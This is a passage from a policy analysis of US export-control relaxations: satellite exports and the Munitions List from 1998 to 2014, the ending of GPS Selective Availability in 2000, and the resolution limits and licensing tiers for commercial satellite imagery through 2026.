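The *New York Times* reported in April 1998 that Loral and Hughes were under criminal investigation. In May the House voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China, and in June it voted 409 to 10 to set up a committee of inquiry under Representative Christopher Cox. The committee widened its investigation to cover supercomputers, machine tools and the theft of nuclear weapons secrets. Its five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously approved a report on 30 December 1998. The report found that both companies had broken export law and that their advice had made Chinese rockets more reliable.

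On 17 October 1998, Clinton signed the law that returned satellites to the Munitions List, more than ten weeks before the Cox committee approved its report and seven months before the public could read it. The press reports and the summer's hearings therefore did more to bring about the law than the committee's findings did. Later accounts often credit the Cox report with the change; one example is the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), a study of the American space industry.

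The law, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1999, left out the House's ban on exports to China. It moved all commercial satellites and their parts to the Munitions List from 15 March 1999, regardless of the buyer. It required a licence for any investigation of a failed launch and government monitoring of foreign launches, with an exception for launches by NATO members and other major allies. It also ended the President's power to remove satellites from the list. Clinton said he "strongly opposed" the transfer, and his officials reportedly drafted an order to preserve the Commerce Department's role. The chairmen of six congressional committees warned him against it, and no order followed.

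The law did not closely fit the failures that prompted it. The 1992 transfer had contributed to the Hughes case, because it left a Commerce official to decide alone. But the 1996 transfer could not have caused the Loral case, because the State Department had licensed the launch of Intelsat 708 and the reviewers had met six months before the transfer took effect. Loral's engineers needed a State Department licence for their advice and did not get one. Stricter monitoring and a clear rule on failure investigations addressed that problem, but reclassifying every satellite part sold to Canada or France did not.

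Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2002 without admitting or denying the charges. In 2003, Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite-making business in 2000, agreed to pay $32 million. The Justice Department closed its criminal investigations of both Loral and Hughes. China lost its foreign launch business, with one commercial launch in 1999 and none from 2000 to 2002.

### One American part and the "ITAR-free" satellite

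The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) govern items on the Munitions List. An American part covered by ITAR stays under State Department control, whatever its size or value, even after a foreign company builds it into something else. A European manufacturer that used a single such valve in a satellite needed permission from Washington to sell the satellite to another country or send it abroad for launch. The Commerce Department's rules are much looser for most destinations, because a foreign product with less than 25% controlled American content by value usually needs no American licence.

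By 2012 the United States was the only country that controlled the re-export of foreign satellites in this way, according to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012). An American manufacturer also needed approval to discuss technical details with a customer or with the insurers, most of whom were in London. By 2006 approval for this kind of technical assistance took more than three months on average.

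Foreign manufacturers could avoid the munitions rules by leaving out American parts. In the early 2000s Alcatel, a French company whose space business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, announced an "ITAR-free" satellite, meaning one with no parts subject to those rules. Its main attraction was that customers could launch it on a Chinese rocket. *The effects of export control on the space industry*, a 2006 essay in The Space Review, reported that Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004. Thales Alenia had dropped the line by 2013, when the State Department found that some of the American electronics in these satellites had been subject to the munitions rules after all.

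Other companies also avoided American parts in smaller products. The Air Force Research Laboratory described how the designers of a European star tracker, a camera used to determine which way a satellite is pointing, replaced its American components with French ones. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), a survey of 3,780 organisations, one American company said that customers in allied countries would do everything they could to avoid ITAR controls: "We are the supplier of last choice." Another had set up a factory in France to handle all its foreign business.

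A control aimed at China had therefore given America's allies a reason to stop buying American parts. It also did little to keep satellites from China, which could buy them from Europe and Israel and was developing its own.

### Did the controls cost American companies their market share?

American companies plainly lost ground after 1999, but how much depends on the measure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's study used three.

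| Measure of the US share | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide revenue from making satellites, including government ones | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched, all orbits | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched to geostationary orbit | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

The last row is the fairest comparison. Most large communications satellites work in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. The figures for all orbits include the Iridium and Globalstar networks, which launched dozens of mostly American-built satellites in the late 1990s. The American share was bound to fall once those networks were complete. The revenue figures include government satellites, so they partly reflect each government's spending on its own industry.

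Even the ten-point fall in geostationary launches may exaggerate the law's effect. A satellite usually takes two or three years from order to launch, so customers had ordered many of those launched between 1999 and 2001 under the old rules. The fall had already reached six points by then.

Industry groups used more dramatic numbers. The Satellite Industry Association told members of Congress that the American share of geostationary satellite orders won by American and European manufacturers had fallen from 76% in 1997 to 45% in 2000. Those shares represent 19 and 13 orders, and 1997 was the peak year. The Space Review put the American share at 83% before 1999 and 50% afterwards. It also claimed that no Chinese operator had since bought a satellite subject to American export rules, which is true only if Hong Kong companies are excluded. According to Kan, APT Satellite, a Hong Kong company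 partly owned by China's state aerospace corporation, ordered one from Loral in January 2001. Loral later bought half of that satellite and arranged for a non-Chinese rocket to launch it.

Estimates of lost sales vary just as widely.

| Source | Period | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Space Review essay | 1999 to about 2005 | $2.5 billion to $6 billion |
| Air Force Research Laboratory survey | 2003–06 | $2.35 billion |
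| Aerospace Industries Association | 1999–2009 | $21 billion |
| Bureau of Industry and Security survey | 2009–12 | $988 million to $2 billion |

The Aerospace Industries Association's figure, which appears in SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012), works out at about $1.9 billion a year, more than three times the annual loss that companies reported to the government for 2003 to 2006. The government surveys deserve more trust because they were mandatory and covered far more companies, but they relied on companies' own estimates of lost sales. In the later survey, 35% of the organisations that used the export control system reported losing sales, and most of those had lost less than $2 million each. Two reported losses of more than $100 million, so a few large answers could greatly change the total.

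These companies also wanted the rules changed. In a survey reported by Defense Daily, more than 90% of satellite and component manufacturers saw a connection between export controls and the industry's decline, which is evidence of what they believed but not of what caused the decline. In *Tilting at windmills*, a law thesis that questioned the case for reform, Burris (2010) gave other reasons why foreign space industries had grown: changes in the market, a desire for independence from the United States, and national pride and profit.

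Each of these explanations has some support. Worldwide commercial launches fell from 40 in 1998 to 16 in 2001, so American companies would have lost sales under any rules. But a slump alone does not explain a lower share, and worldwide revenue from making satellites averaged about $10 billion a year both before and after the change. European industrial policy is a better alternative explanation. American companies told the Air Force Research Laboratory that Europeans preferred to buy from one another, and the French government owned part of Alcatel. However, the European Space Agency also paid for substitutes for American parts, partly to escape the ITAR, so the controls may have strengthened the policy that critics treat as a separate cause.

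Licensing delays seem to have hurt companies more than refusals did. The State Department denied fewer than 1% of licence applications between 2003 and 2006, and companies blamed their lost sales mainly on the time the process took. Defenders of the State Department replied that GAO had found similar licensing times at the State and Commerce Departments in 2001. Even if the times were similar, many of the licences would not have been needed under the Commerce Department's rules.

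The controls probably cost American companies business, especially makers of small parts that a foreign customer could easily replace, but the evidence does not show that the controls caused the whole fall in market share. The industry was not close to collapse. Exports made up about a tenth of its sales or less between 2003 and 2006, its workforce grew by 22% in four years, and 70% of the companies whose finances could be checked for the Air Force study were at low financial risk.

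### The assessment of April 2012

Companies lobbied against the 1999 law for more than a decade without success. Bills to return control of satellite exports to the Commerce Department failed in 2000 and 2001, even though the 2001 bill would have left launches from China under State Department control. In 2009 President Obama ordered a review of the whole export control system, and Congress asked, in section 1248 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2010, for an assessment of the risks of moving satellites off the Munitions List.

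An interim report in May 2011 judged the risk of moving communications satellites to looser export controls manageable, according to SpaceDaily's *Satellite Industry Applauds Interim Assessment Of Satellite Export Control Policy* (2011). Experts from the Defense and State Departments worked with the intelligence agencies and NASA on the final report. A Defense official said they had gone "item by item, technology by technology", according to *Report Urges Lifting Some Satellite Export Controls*.

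| Safe to move to the Commerce list | To stay on the Munitions List |
|---|---|
| Communications satellites with no classified components | Satellites with a purely military or intelligence mission |
| Lower-performance satellites for observing the Earth | High-performance satellites for observing the Earth |
| Parts for these satellites, below set performance levels | Parts found only in the more sensitive satellites |
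| | Technical help with foreign launches, including failure investigations |

The Departments of Defense and State warned that a country with little experience in space could use the satellites in the left-hand column for basic military communications or to jam other satellites. They still argued that the technology was no longer critical to America's military lead, that foreign companies sold much of it, and that the Commerce Department's rules could manage the remaining risk. Their evidence of foreign availability was thinner than their evidence that the danger was lower, since the findings described foreign suppliers in general terms and gave no figures for their output or sales.

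The strongest evidence concerned exports to allies. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7% of them without conditions and another 4% with conditions. Officials were spending most of their effort on sales they were always going to allow.

The assessment also separated hardware from expertise, which the 1999 law had not done well. It judged that leaks of expertise could do the most harm, so it kept launch services and failure investigations under the stricter rules. It noted that the law required American monitoring and guards in Russia for an empty table that had held a satellite before launch. Yet the law required no monitoring when American and Russian engineers discussed how to modify a Russian rocket engine. The departments asked to be allowed to assign monitors according to risk.

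This is the best example of risk reassessment among the cases so far. Officials examined the danger before the change, published their reasoning and followed most of it in the new rules. They were not neutral, because the administration already wanted to reform export controls. But companies had lobbied unsuccessfully for years before the assessment and succeeded within a year of it, which suggests that the assessment gave Congress a reason to act that the companies could not.

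### Easier access for most countries, but not for China

The House passed a defence bill with a satellite provision in May 2012, but The Space Review reported that some in the industry still doubted reform would happen that year. The final law, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2013, gave the President back the power to decide which list satellites belonged on. It also required a policy of denying exports of the transferred items to China, North Korea and any state sponsor of terrorism.

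The Defense Department then reviewed the items again. It kept an item on the Munitions List if it was inherently military, or if it gave the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage and was available almost exclusively from American suppliers. Foreign availability thus became part of the test. The government published the new rules in May 2014, and most took effect that November.

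Exporters still needed a licence for most destinations, but they could send many items to the 36 friendly countries under a standing exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security calculated that 13 of the industry's top 20 foreign markets qualified. Applying for a licence was free, and companies no longer had to pay a registration fee or wait for a purchase order first. Licences normally lasted four years. The 25% rule also applied to most countries, which removed much of the reason for building satellites without American parts.

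China got none of these benefits. The sanctions imposed after the 1989 crackdown banned exports of munitions to China but not of dual-use parts built into a foreign satellite, so moving satellite parts to the Commerce list could have opened a gap. The departments saw this problem in 2012 and proposed that the 25% rule not apply to countries under an American arms embargo. As a result, a European satellite with even one specially designed American connector still needs an American licence to go to China, which officials will normally refuse.

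The bar on China is hard to justify by foreign availability alone. The 2012 assessment admitted that the United States could not keep space technology from countries of concern, and by 2006 China was selling communications satellites of its own design to Nigeria and Venezuela. The departments instead defended strict treatment on the grounds that China was actively seeking American space technology for military use and had not kept its promises to control missile exports. The bar also made it politically easier to loosen the rules for everyone else, because Congress had reversed the earlier relaxation over concerns about China.

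Later reforms followed the same pattern. In January 2017 the government moved more items to the Commerce list, including the James Webb Space Telescope, a joint project with Europe and Canada. In October 2024 the Commerce Department removed licence requirements for some spacecraft exports to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and eased them for exports of less sensitive parts to more than 40 countries, not including China.

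## GPS: ending the deliberate degradation of civilian signals

Until May 2000, the US military deliberately made GPS less accurate for civilians, a practice known as Selective Availability (SA). It could not limit access with licences because anyone with a receiver could pick up the satellites' signals free of charge. When President Clinton ended SA, he announced that the United States had shown it could block GPS in one region while leaving it on elsewhere. This is the strongest candidate so far for a relaxation based on better protection, or defensive maturity, although by then SA no longer kept accurate positions from anyone willing to make a modest effort.

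### How the military added the errors

A GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive, converts this into a distance, and calculates its position from its distances to several satellites. A clock error of a ten-millionth of a second puts the distance off by about 30 metres, which is how far the signal travels in that time. Under SA, the military constantly varied the timing of the satellites' clocks and could also falsify the data on their orbits. *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a study by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reports that civilian positions were then accurate to within 100 metres 95% of the time. Military receivers used secret keys to remove the errors, which reduced the figure to about 21 metres.

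According to the official *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, the military introduced SA on 25 March 1990, reduced the errors to zero that September after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and restored them in July 1991. The armed forces did not yet have enough military receivers and many troops relied on civilian ones, so SA was off during the first major war in which it could have been useful.

### How differential GPS removed them

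Differential GPS uses a receiver station at a precisely surveyed point. Because the station's position is known, it can calculate the error in each satellite's signal. It then broadcasts corrections to nearby receivers, which the same errors affect in nearly the same way. For example, if a satellite seems 60 metres farther from the station than it is, a ship in the harbour can use the correction to subtract 60 metres from its own measured distance to that satellite.

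Differential GPS removes accidental errors as well as deliberate ones, so a civilian using it could get a better position than a soldier with an ordinary military receiver. *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a research summary from the think tank RAND, reports that it typically reduced the error from about 100 metres to 5–10 metres or less. By 1995, commercial services in most populated parts of the world offered accuracy close to one metre.

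The US government was also helping people get round its own control. SA made it harder for the Coast Guard to guide ships safely into harbour, so the Coast Guard built a chain of differential stations. The network began operating in January 1996 and was due to cover the entire continental US coast. The Federal Aviation Administration was planning a similar service for aircraft, with corrections broadcast from satellites.

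### Conflicting advice in 1995

The National Research Council recommended that the government set Selective Availability (SA) to zero immediately, keep the ability to restore it for three years, and then deactivate it. It called SA "a strategy that ultimately will fail". Defense officials had argued that an enemy would probably use the plain civilian signal, because differential GPS took more skill, and that American forces could jam or destroy differential stations. The council replied that an enemy able to build satellite-guided weapons could also manage a differential station. The equipment was small, took less than an hour to install, and could transmit in weak or very short bursts that were hard to detect.

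The Council's alternative was to jam the civilian signal within a war zone, an approach later called regional denial. A jammer drowns out the faint satellite signal by transmitting noise on the same frequency. The civilian signal used one frequency, while the encrypted military signal used both that frequency and a second one, so American forces could in principle jam the first and keep using the second. The Council argued that American forces would need to jam the civilian signal even with SA on, since a missile that lands within 100 metres of its target can still cause serious damage.

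Under this plan, American jamming could stop American troops from getting a position, because military receivers usually had to find the civilian signal before they could lock on to the military one. The Council thought that receivers able to find the military signal directly were technically possible, and that the armed forces could learn to operate under jamming in less than three years.

RAND gave the White House more cautious advice. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues 1995), the full version of its study, recommended keeping SA until the military had demonstrated countermeasures and the government had consulted its allies. The study estimated that SA could make a cruise missile with a conventional warhead less likely to destroy a small target, such as a single building. SA made little difference to attacks on airfields and ports, or to missiles carrying weapons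 of mass destruction.

They also pointed out a diplomatic problem with relying on jamming. An enemy might use a differential service based in a neutral country, or one that civilian ships and aircraft needed for safety. Some differential stations had radio signals that could travel hundreds of kilometres at night. The United States might be able to block such a service but be reluctant to, particularly before a war had begun.

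The Council and RAND both expected SA to become less useful and wanted the military to develop ways of denying GPS to an enemy. They disagreed about whether the United States could safely relax the control before the military had them. The Council had the stronger argument on SA's military value, because differential GPS was already spreading. But RAND's advice allowed for the possibility that jamming would be harder than expected.

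### A substitute as a condition

In February 1996 Congress passed a law, reprinted in the U.S. Code, that would prohibit SA after 1 May unless the Defense Department submitted a plan for a substitute. The plan had to explain how the military would deny GPS to hostile forces without hindering American troops or civilian users, and how it would make its own receivers harder to jam. It also had to give a date by which each capability could be ready.

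Clinton approved a new GPS policy that March. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) stated that the government intended to end SA within a decade, while giving the armed forces time and resources to prepare. It directed the Defense Department to develop measures against hostile use of GPS and required the President to decide each year, starting in 2000, whether to continue SA. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which also tightened controls on supercomputers, Congress made developing those measures a permanent duty. The U.S. Code's *Global Positioning System* states that they are meant to make continuous use of SA "unnecessary".

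In October 1998 the Defense Department was not ready to end SA. Its *1998 Biennial Report to Congress on the Global Positioning System* called SA "currently the only effective means" of controlling access to full GPS accuracy. The department said that the timing depended on its ability to deploy an alternative, and that it was too early to name a date. It was still reviewing the options under a programme called Navigation Warfare, or Navwar. It also predicted that foreign armed forces would use GPS more, particularly to guide weapons.

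The GPS case is much better evidence of defensive maturity than the cases of encryption or supercomputers. Officials identified the protection they needed years before they relaxed the control, and they kept the control in place while they worked on that protection.

### What the military had demonstrated by May 2000

Public evidence shows that the military had working equipment, but there is little on how well it performed. A $55 million demonstration programme on GPS vulnerability began in 1995, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *The year of decision for GPS vulnerability*. In February 2000, the defence contractor Lockheed Martin announced that it had developed a system for the Air Force that could deny an enemy access to GPS. Nextgov's *Navigation warfare heats up* (2000) reported that the system included a programmable transmitter for the GPS frequency band, but the company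 would not give details because they were classified.

Declassified memos released by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) support the claim that tests had succeeded. On 26 April 2000, White House staff wrote that the military had demonstrated new ways to block GPS regionally. They acknowledged that ending SA was "not risk-free" but reported that all the agencies involved thought the risks acceptable. When the White House announced the decision on 1 May, Arthur Money, the assistant defence secretary responsible for communications and intelligence, said the military had now proved regional denial well enough to end SA (Nextgov, *Clinton lifts GPS blinders*, 2000). Clinton's *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) also cited the military's demonstrated ability to block GPS regionally.

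Blocking the civilian signal was fairly easy. Nextgov's *DOD to step up defense of GPS signals* (1999) reported that a low-cost Russian jammer had been on sale since about 1997. It was harder to block the signal over a whole war zone without disrupting American forces or civilians outside the zone. No published document gives the area that the tests covered or shows how American troops performed during them.

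The military had also not finished putting the new equipment into service. In 1998, the Defense Department had made deployment the condition for ending SA, but in 2000 the government accepted a demonstration instead. After SA ended, the government's *Frequently Asked Questions* still described the armed forces as committed to the "development and deployment" of regional denial. Defense Department field tests that ended in 2004 found possible weaknesses in American weapons when GPS was degraded or unavailable.

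### The switch-off

The satellites stopped adding errors at about 04:05 UTC on 2 May 2000. *Data From the First Week*, a set of measurements from stations around the world, shows that the change took a minute or two. Existing civilian receivers became more accurate without any modification. Via Satellite's *President Ends GPS Selective Availability* (2000) gave the expected error as 12 metres or less 95% of the time, and 6 metres or less half the time.

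| Service | Approximate error |
|---|---|
| Civilian GPS with SA | 100 metres |
| Military GPS, official specification in 1995 | 21 metres |
| Civilian GPS after SA, as expected in May 2000 | 12 metres |
| Differential GPS | 5 to 10 metres, or less |

Civilian and military receivers both usually performed better than the conservative official specifications, so the 12-metre figure does not mean that civilian receivers had become more accurate than military ones.

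Clinton's order kept SA in reserve by barring the Defense Department from doing anything that would prevent the military from turning it back on. The President's advisers thought SA might be useful against a sudden new threat, and removing it from the satellites would have been expensive. But Pace and colleagues had described the argument that restoring SA would be politically difficult once civilians depended on the better signal. The option to restore it therefore probably became less useful each year.

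### Other reasons for ending SA

Defense Secretary William Cohen had concluded that Selective Availability offered "minimal military utility", and that the economic and international benefits of better civilian GPS far outweighed it. A recent threat assessment had also found that enemy weapons using GPS for targeting had not appeared as expected. Only 18 months earlier, the department had predicted growing use of such weapons, so the finding is evidence that it had reassessed the risk. The library has withheld most of Cohen's memo, so it is unclear how much he relied on the new assessment and how much on the ability to deny GPS signals regionally.

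Differential GPS probably did most to reduce SA's military value. Without it, ending SA would have given an enemy much better accuracy, and the Defense Department would have had a stronger reason to wait until it had deployed a substitute. But the military had known about differential GPS for years, so it does less to explain why the government ended SA in 2000.

Foreign satellites mattered in two ways. Russia's GLONASS system broadcast a civilian signal without deliberate errors, and in 1995 the National Research Council expected it to be complete within a year. Russia then failed to replace many of its ageing satellites, so GLONASS was a weaker alternative by 2000 than it had seemed in 1995. Europe's Galileo system was still only planned, but it influenced the timing of the US decision. National security adviser Samuel Berger and science adviser Neal Lane told Clinton that a decision "now"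 might influence European governments that were considering whether to build Galileo. They wrote, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development." Europe built it anyway, and it began service in 2016.

The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) counted more than 4 million users and projected that the market would double within three years, from $8 billion to over $16 billion. But companies' interests in ending SA differed, because some made money by selling differential corrections. Pace and colleagues also found that falling prices increased sales more than better accuracy did. The case that industry pressure ended SA is therefore weaker than the case that it loosened controls on computers or encryption.

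Aviation Today's *The real reason selective availability was turned off* (2000) reported other theories, including that the White House wanted to help Vice President Gore's presidential campaign or improve its position at an international conference on radio frequencies. The released memos do not mention either motive.

The decision had several causes. Differential GPS and the lower threat estimate made Selective Availability (SA) less valuable, and the wish to discourage Europe from building Galileo gave the White House a reason to act quickly. The ability to deny GPS signals regionally seems to have persuaded the Defense Department to agree six years before the deadline. In 1998 the department had refused to set a date without a substitute, and it recommended ending SA once it had demonstrated one.

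### Jamming and cheap guided weapons since 2000

The government did not restore SA after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That month, the board that managed GPS said the United States had no intention of using SA again and could deny the signal to an enemy within a war zone, according to the official summary *Selective Availability*. In September 2007, the government decided to buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature, as the Department of Defense announced in *DoD Permanently Discontinues Procurement Of Global Positioning System Selective Availability* (2007). The decision removed the option of restoring SA, which Clinton had kept.

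Later wars showed that jamming works but that the other side can use it too. Iraq tried to jam American GPS-guided weapons in 2003, and American commanders said they had destroyed six of its jammers, one with a GPS-guided bomb. Russia has jammed GPS more effectively in Ukraine, making some American-supplied guided shells and bombs much less accurate.

Cheap satellite-guided weapons had not appeared by 2000, contrary to expectations, but they are now common. Since 2022, Russia has launched large numbers of Iranian-designed Shahed drones at Ukrainian cities and power stations. The drones combine satellite navigation with sensors that track their own movement. Ukraine has sent some of them off course by jamming their receivers or transmitting false signals, and Russia has responded by fitting antennas that are harder to jam. Methods of denying satellite signals within a region therefore need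 constant improvement, and they can fail against a weapon that reaches its target without those signals. White House (2021) policy defines navigation warfare to include electronic warfare, space operations and attacks on computer networks.

Jamming has also been difficult to confine to war zones. Airline pilots over the Baltic and the eastern Mediterranean have repeatedly lost GPS or received false positions because of military interference. The 1996 policy called for protection that would not unduly disrupt civilian users, and jamming on this scale does not meet that standard.

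These problems do not show that the United States should have kept SA. An error of 100 metres might make a drone miss a single transformer, but many modern receivers can also use GLONASS, Galileo and China's BeiDou, whose satellites the United States does not control. A jammer can block all four systems within its range.

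## Satellite imagery: resolution limits tied to what foreign companies sell

A company needs a US government licence to operate a private imaging satellite from the United States, so the government can restrict the images the satellite produces. For years it limited how sharp the images could be, and it eased those limits one decision at a time. A rule it adopted in 2020 ends most restrictions once a foreign company sells comparable images or a deadline passes.

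### What sharper images show

The usual measure of sharpness is ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 2 metres, a car fills about two pixels and looks like a smudge. At 50 centimetres it fills about 30, enough to tell it from a lorry. Halving the distance quadruples the number of pixels, so a change in a limit that sounds small can make a large difference to what an image shows.

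Governments worried that an enemy without spy satellites could buy pictures of air bases, count the aircraft and choose targets. An image's age also matters. A two-week-old picture is unlikely to show where a ship is now, but may still be good enough for attacking a radar station.

### Licences and limits from 1992 to 2014

No private imaging satellites existed when Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act in 1992. The Act made the Commerce Department responsible for licensing them, and the department gave the work to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), its weather and oceans agency.

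President Clinton's Presidential Decision Directive 23 set the policy for these licences in March 1994. It favoured satellites whose images would be no better than those already on sale, or planned, elsewhere. France was then selling 10-metre images and Russia 2-metre ones. The government kept the power to order companies to stop taking or selling images in a crisis, a power that became known as shutter control.

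Later licences let companies sell images with a resolution as fine as 50 centimetres. By 2008 the GeoEye-1 satellite could take 41-centimetre images, but its owner had to degrade them before selling them to anyone except the US government.

In June 2014 the Commerce Department agreed to a request from DigitalGlobe, which had bought GeoEye, to lower the limit to 25 centimetres. Images from France's Pléiades satellites were by then on sale at 50 centimetres, so the change let an American company stay ahead of its main rival. DigitalGlobe's lobbying only partly explains the decision, because the director of national intelligence had said that April that the intelligence agencies supported the request.

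### The special limit for Israel

Congress tied the limit directly to foreign competition for images of one country, Israel. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1997, allows American companies to sell such images only if they are "no more detailed or precise" than those available from commercial sources outside the United States. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists pointed out to NPR (2023) that American territory has no such protection.

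The limit stayed at 2 metres for more than two decades, although it was supposed to follow the market. It could change only when the Commerce Department published a finding on what foreign companies were selling. Al-Shabaka's *The US Law Restricting Satellite Imagery of Palestine-Israel*, a critique from a Palestinian policy network, said 22 years after the law passed that foreign companies were already offering images at resolutions of 0.4 to 0.7 metres.

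Archaeologists studying sites in the region also wanted sharper images. *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant* (Fradley, 2020) describes a campaign led by Fradley and a colleague, Andrea Zerbini. In June 2020 Brothers, a NOAA official, presented new findings to the agency's advisory committee (*Kyl-Bingaman Update*, 2020). The department published them in July and moved the limit to 0.4 metres, which allows 25 times as many pixels for the same area. Officials had been slow to apply the legal test, which was foreign availability.

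The limit may fall behind what foreign companies sell again. NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023* (2023) listed French and Chinese satellites with a resolution of 0.3 metres. Those satellites alone would not change the limit, because the law ties it to the images of Israel that are on sale, not to what a satellite can do.

### The tiers of 2020

In May 2019 the Commerce Department proposed sorting satellites by risk, using fixed technical criteria. Companies objected that almost every commercial satellite would count as high-risk. The department then sorted satellites by whether anyone else already offered comparable images, as several commenters and its own advisory committee had suggested.

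The department explained the change in the Federal Register's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), saying that restricting an American company would not prevent the harm if a buyer could get the same images from a foreign one. The final rule took effect on 20 July 2020.

| Tier | Who else offers comparable images | Main conditions | Licences in mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources that NOAA does not license, such as foreign companies | Basic duties and the Israel limit | 74 |
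| 2 | Only other companies that NOAA licenses | The same, plus shutter control and limits on photographing other satellites | 1 |
| 3 | Nobody | The same as tier 2, plus possible temporary conditions | 22 |

About three-quarters of the licences were therefore exempt from shutter control.

NOAA assigns the tier within seven days of accepting an application as complete, after consulting the Defense and State Departments as appropriate. If either disagrees, a senior official can ask NOAA to reconsider and then take the dispute to a committee of the agencies involved. NOAA must normally decide on the licence within 60 days, and it presumes the company will follow the rules unless it has specific evidence to the contrary.

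### How a satellite moves between tiers

Suppose an American company launches a radar satellite that takes sharper images than any already for sale. The satellite starts in tier 3. If another American company begins selling equivalent images, NOAA can move the first satellite to tier 2. Once a Finnish company sells them too, NOAA can move both American satellites to tier 1, where the companies no longer have to obey shutter control orders.

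The move happens only if NOAA decides that the foreign images are a market substitute. Under the current regulations, the eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), officials compare sharpness, how often the satellite can photograph the same place, and any restrictions that foreign governments impose. The images must also be "readily and consistently obtainable". India's Cartosat-3 could take 0.25-metre images, for example, but NOAA did not use it as a benchmark because India tightly restricted access to them.

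Companies can speed up the process by sending NOAA evidence of what their rivals sell. NOAA says in its *Tier Categorization* that it will update its comparison thresholds at least quarterly. This should prevent a delay as long as the one over Israel, though officials still have to check what is on the market.

A satellite normally moves only to a less strict tier. The government cannot add conditions to an existing licence just because it has become more worried. A company that asks to upgrade its satellite can end up in a stricter tier, but NOAA must warn it first, and the company can then withdraw the request.

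### Temporary conditions and their removal in 2023

The Defense and State Departments can ask for extra restrictions on a tier 3 satellite, such as a limit on image sharpness. NOAA must consider whether the risk is specific and compelling, whether the restriction would work, and whether the government or the company could deal with the risk in another way. But NOAA has to accept the requesting department's answers as final unless it takes the dispute to a higher level, which weakens the test.

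The time limit is a stronger constraint. A condition lasts for up to a year after the government first gets images good enough to evaluate the satellite, and NOAA can extend it twice, by a year each time. After three years, the condition ends unless the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State personally asks for more time.

The first conditions reached this limit on 19 July 2023, and NOAA removed 39 of them, as Spatial Source's *NOAA removes restrictive EO licence conditions* reported. The Defense Department had not made a compelling case for keeping them, according to Breaking Defense, a trade news site. Under the old system, the restrictions would have stayed in place even without such a case. NOAA did not publish a detailed list of the removed conditions, so outsiders cannot judge how dangerous the newly permitted images might be.

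The three-year restrictions were meant to give the government time to protect itself against new kinds of images before foreign companies could sell them too. This resembles defensive maturity, but the rule allows a restriction to end before the protection exists. By contrast, the Defense Department kept its control on GPS until it had demonstrated a substitute.

Some evidence suggests that the military did not use the time well. In April 2026 General Chance Saltzman, head of the US Space Force, said the armed forces were not in the habit of including an enemy's use of commercial images in their war games. Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) quotes him: "we better start doing" it.

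### Did caution hand the market to foreign companies?

In *H200*, an essay on the failures of export controls, Lewis argues that American caution helped foreign competitors grow and caused the United States to lose markets it could have dominated. He mainly criticizes officials' reluctance to approve exports of imaging satellites, rather than limits on images, and he gives no sales figures. The Commerce Department made a similar but more cautious claim in 2020, writing that strict rules had "arguably" led some companies to set up abroad.

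The department's best example was radar. American licences barred companies from selling radar images sharper than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors sold them at 0.24 metres, so customers who needed the sharper images had to buy them abroad. The limit on images of Israel had the same effect in a much smaller market.

The department's count of satellite systems is weaker evidence. It knew of about 29 foreign systems in 2006 and estimated that more than 250 others had since begun operating or were planned. But that figure includes systems that might never be launched, and American licences also rose, from 25 to 73. Many governments wanted their own satellites for military reasons, regardless of what American companies were allowed to sell.

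The 22 licences in tier 3 in 2023 show that American companies could still offer images that nobody else did. The companies probably lost sales in radar and a few other areas because of the limits, but the available figures do not show that they lost the market as a whole.

### Withheld images of war zones

The US government has never formally used shutter control, according to *Blind Spots* (2026) in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. In 2023 two American companies, Planet Labs and Maxar, limited or delayed images of Gaza.

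The widest restrictions came after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In early March, Planet, whose satellites photograph most of the world's land every day, began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf by four days. It soon extended the delay to 14 days and included images of Iran, and said the decision was its own. Industry sources told Breaking Defense that officials had quietly urged companies to limit access.

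On 4 April Planet said it would indefinitely withhold images of the region taken from 9 March onward. This time it told customers that the government had asked all providers to do so "voluntarily". Vantor, Maxar's successor, also restricted images of parts of the region, but told Reuters that it was following its own long-standing policy and that the government had not contacted it (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*).

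The companies made these decisions without legal orders, but not entirely freely. The US government is the largest customer of both companies, which gives them a strong reason to agree to its requests. A request also avoids the limits on a formal order, which should cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary, and which tier 1 companies do not have to obey.

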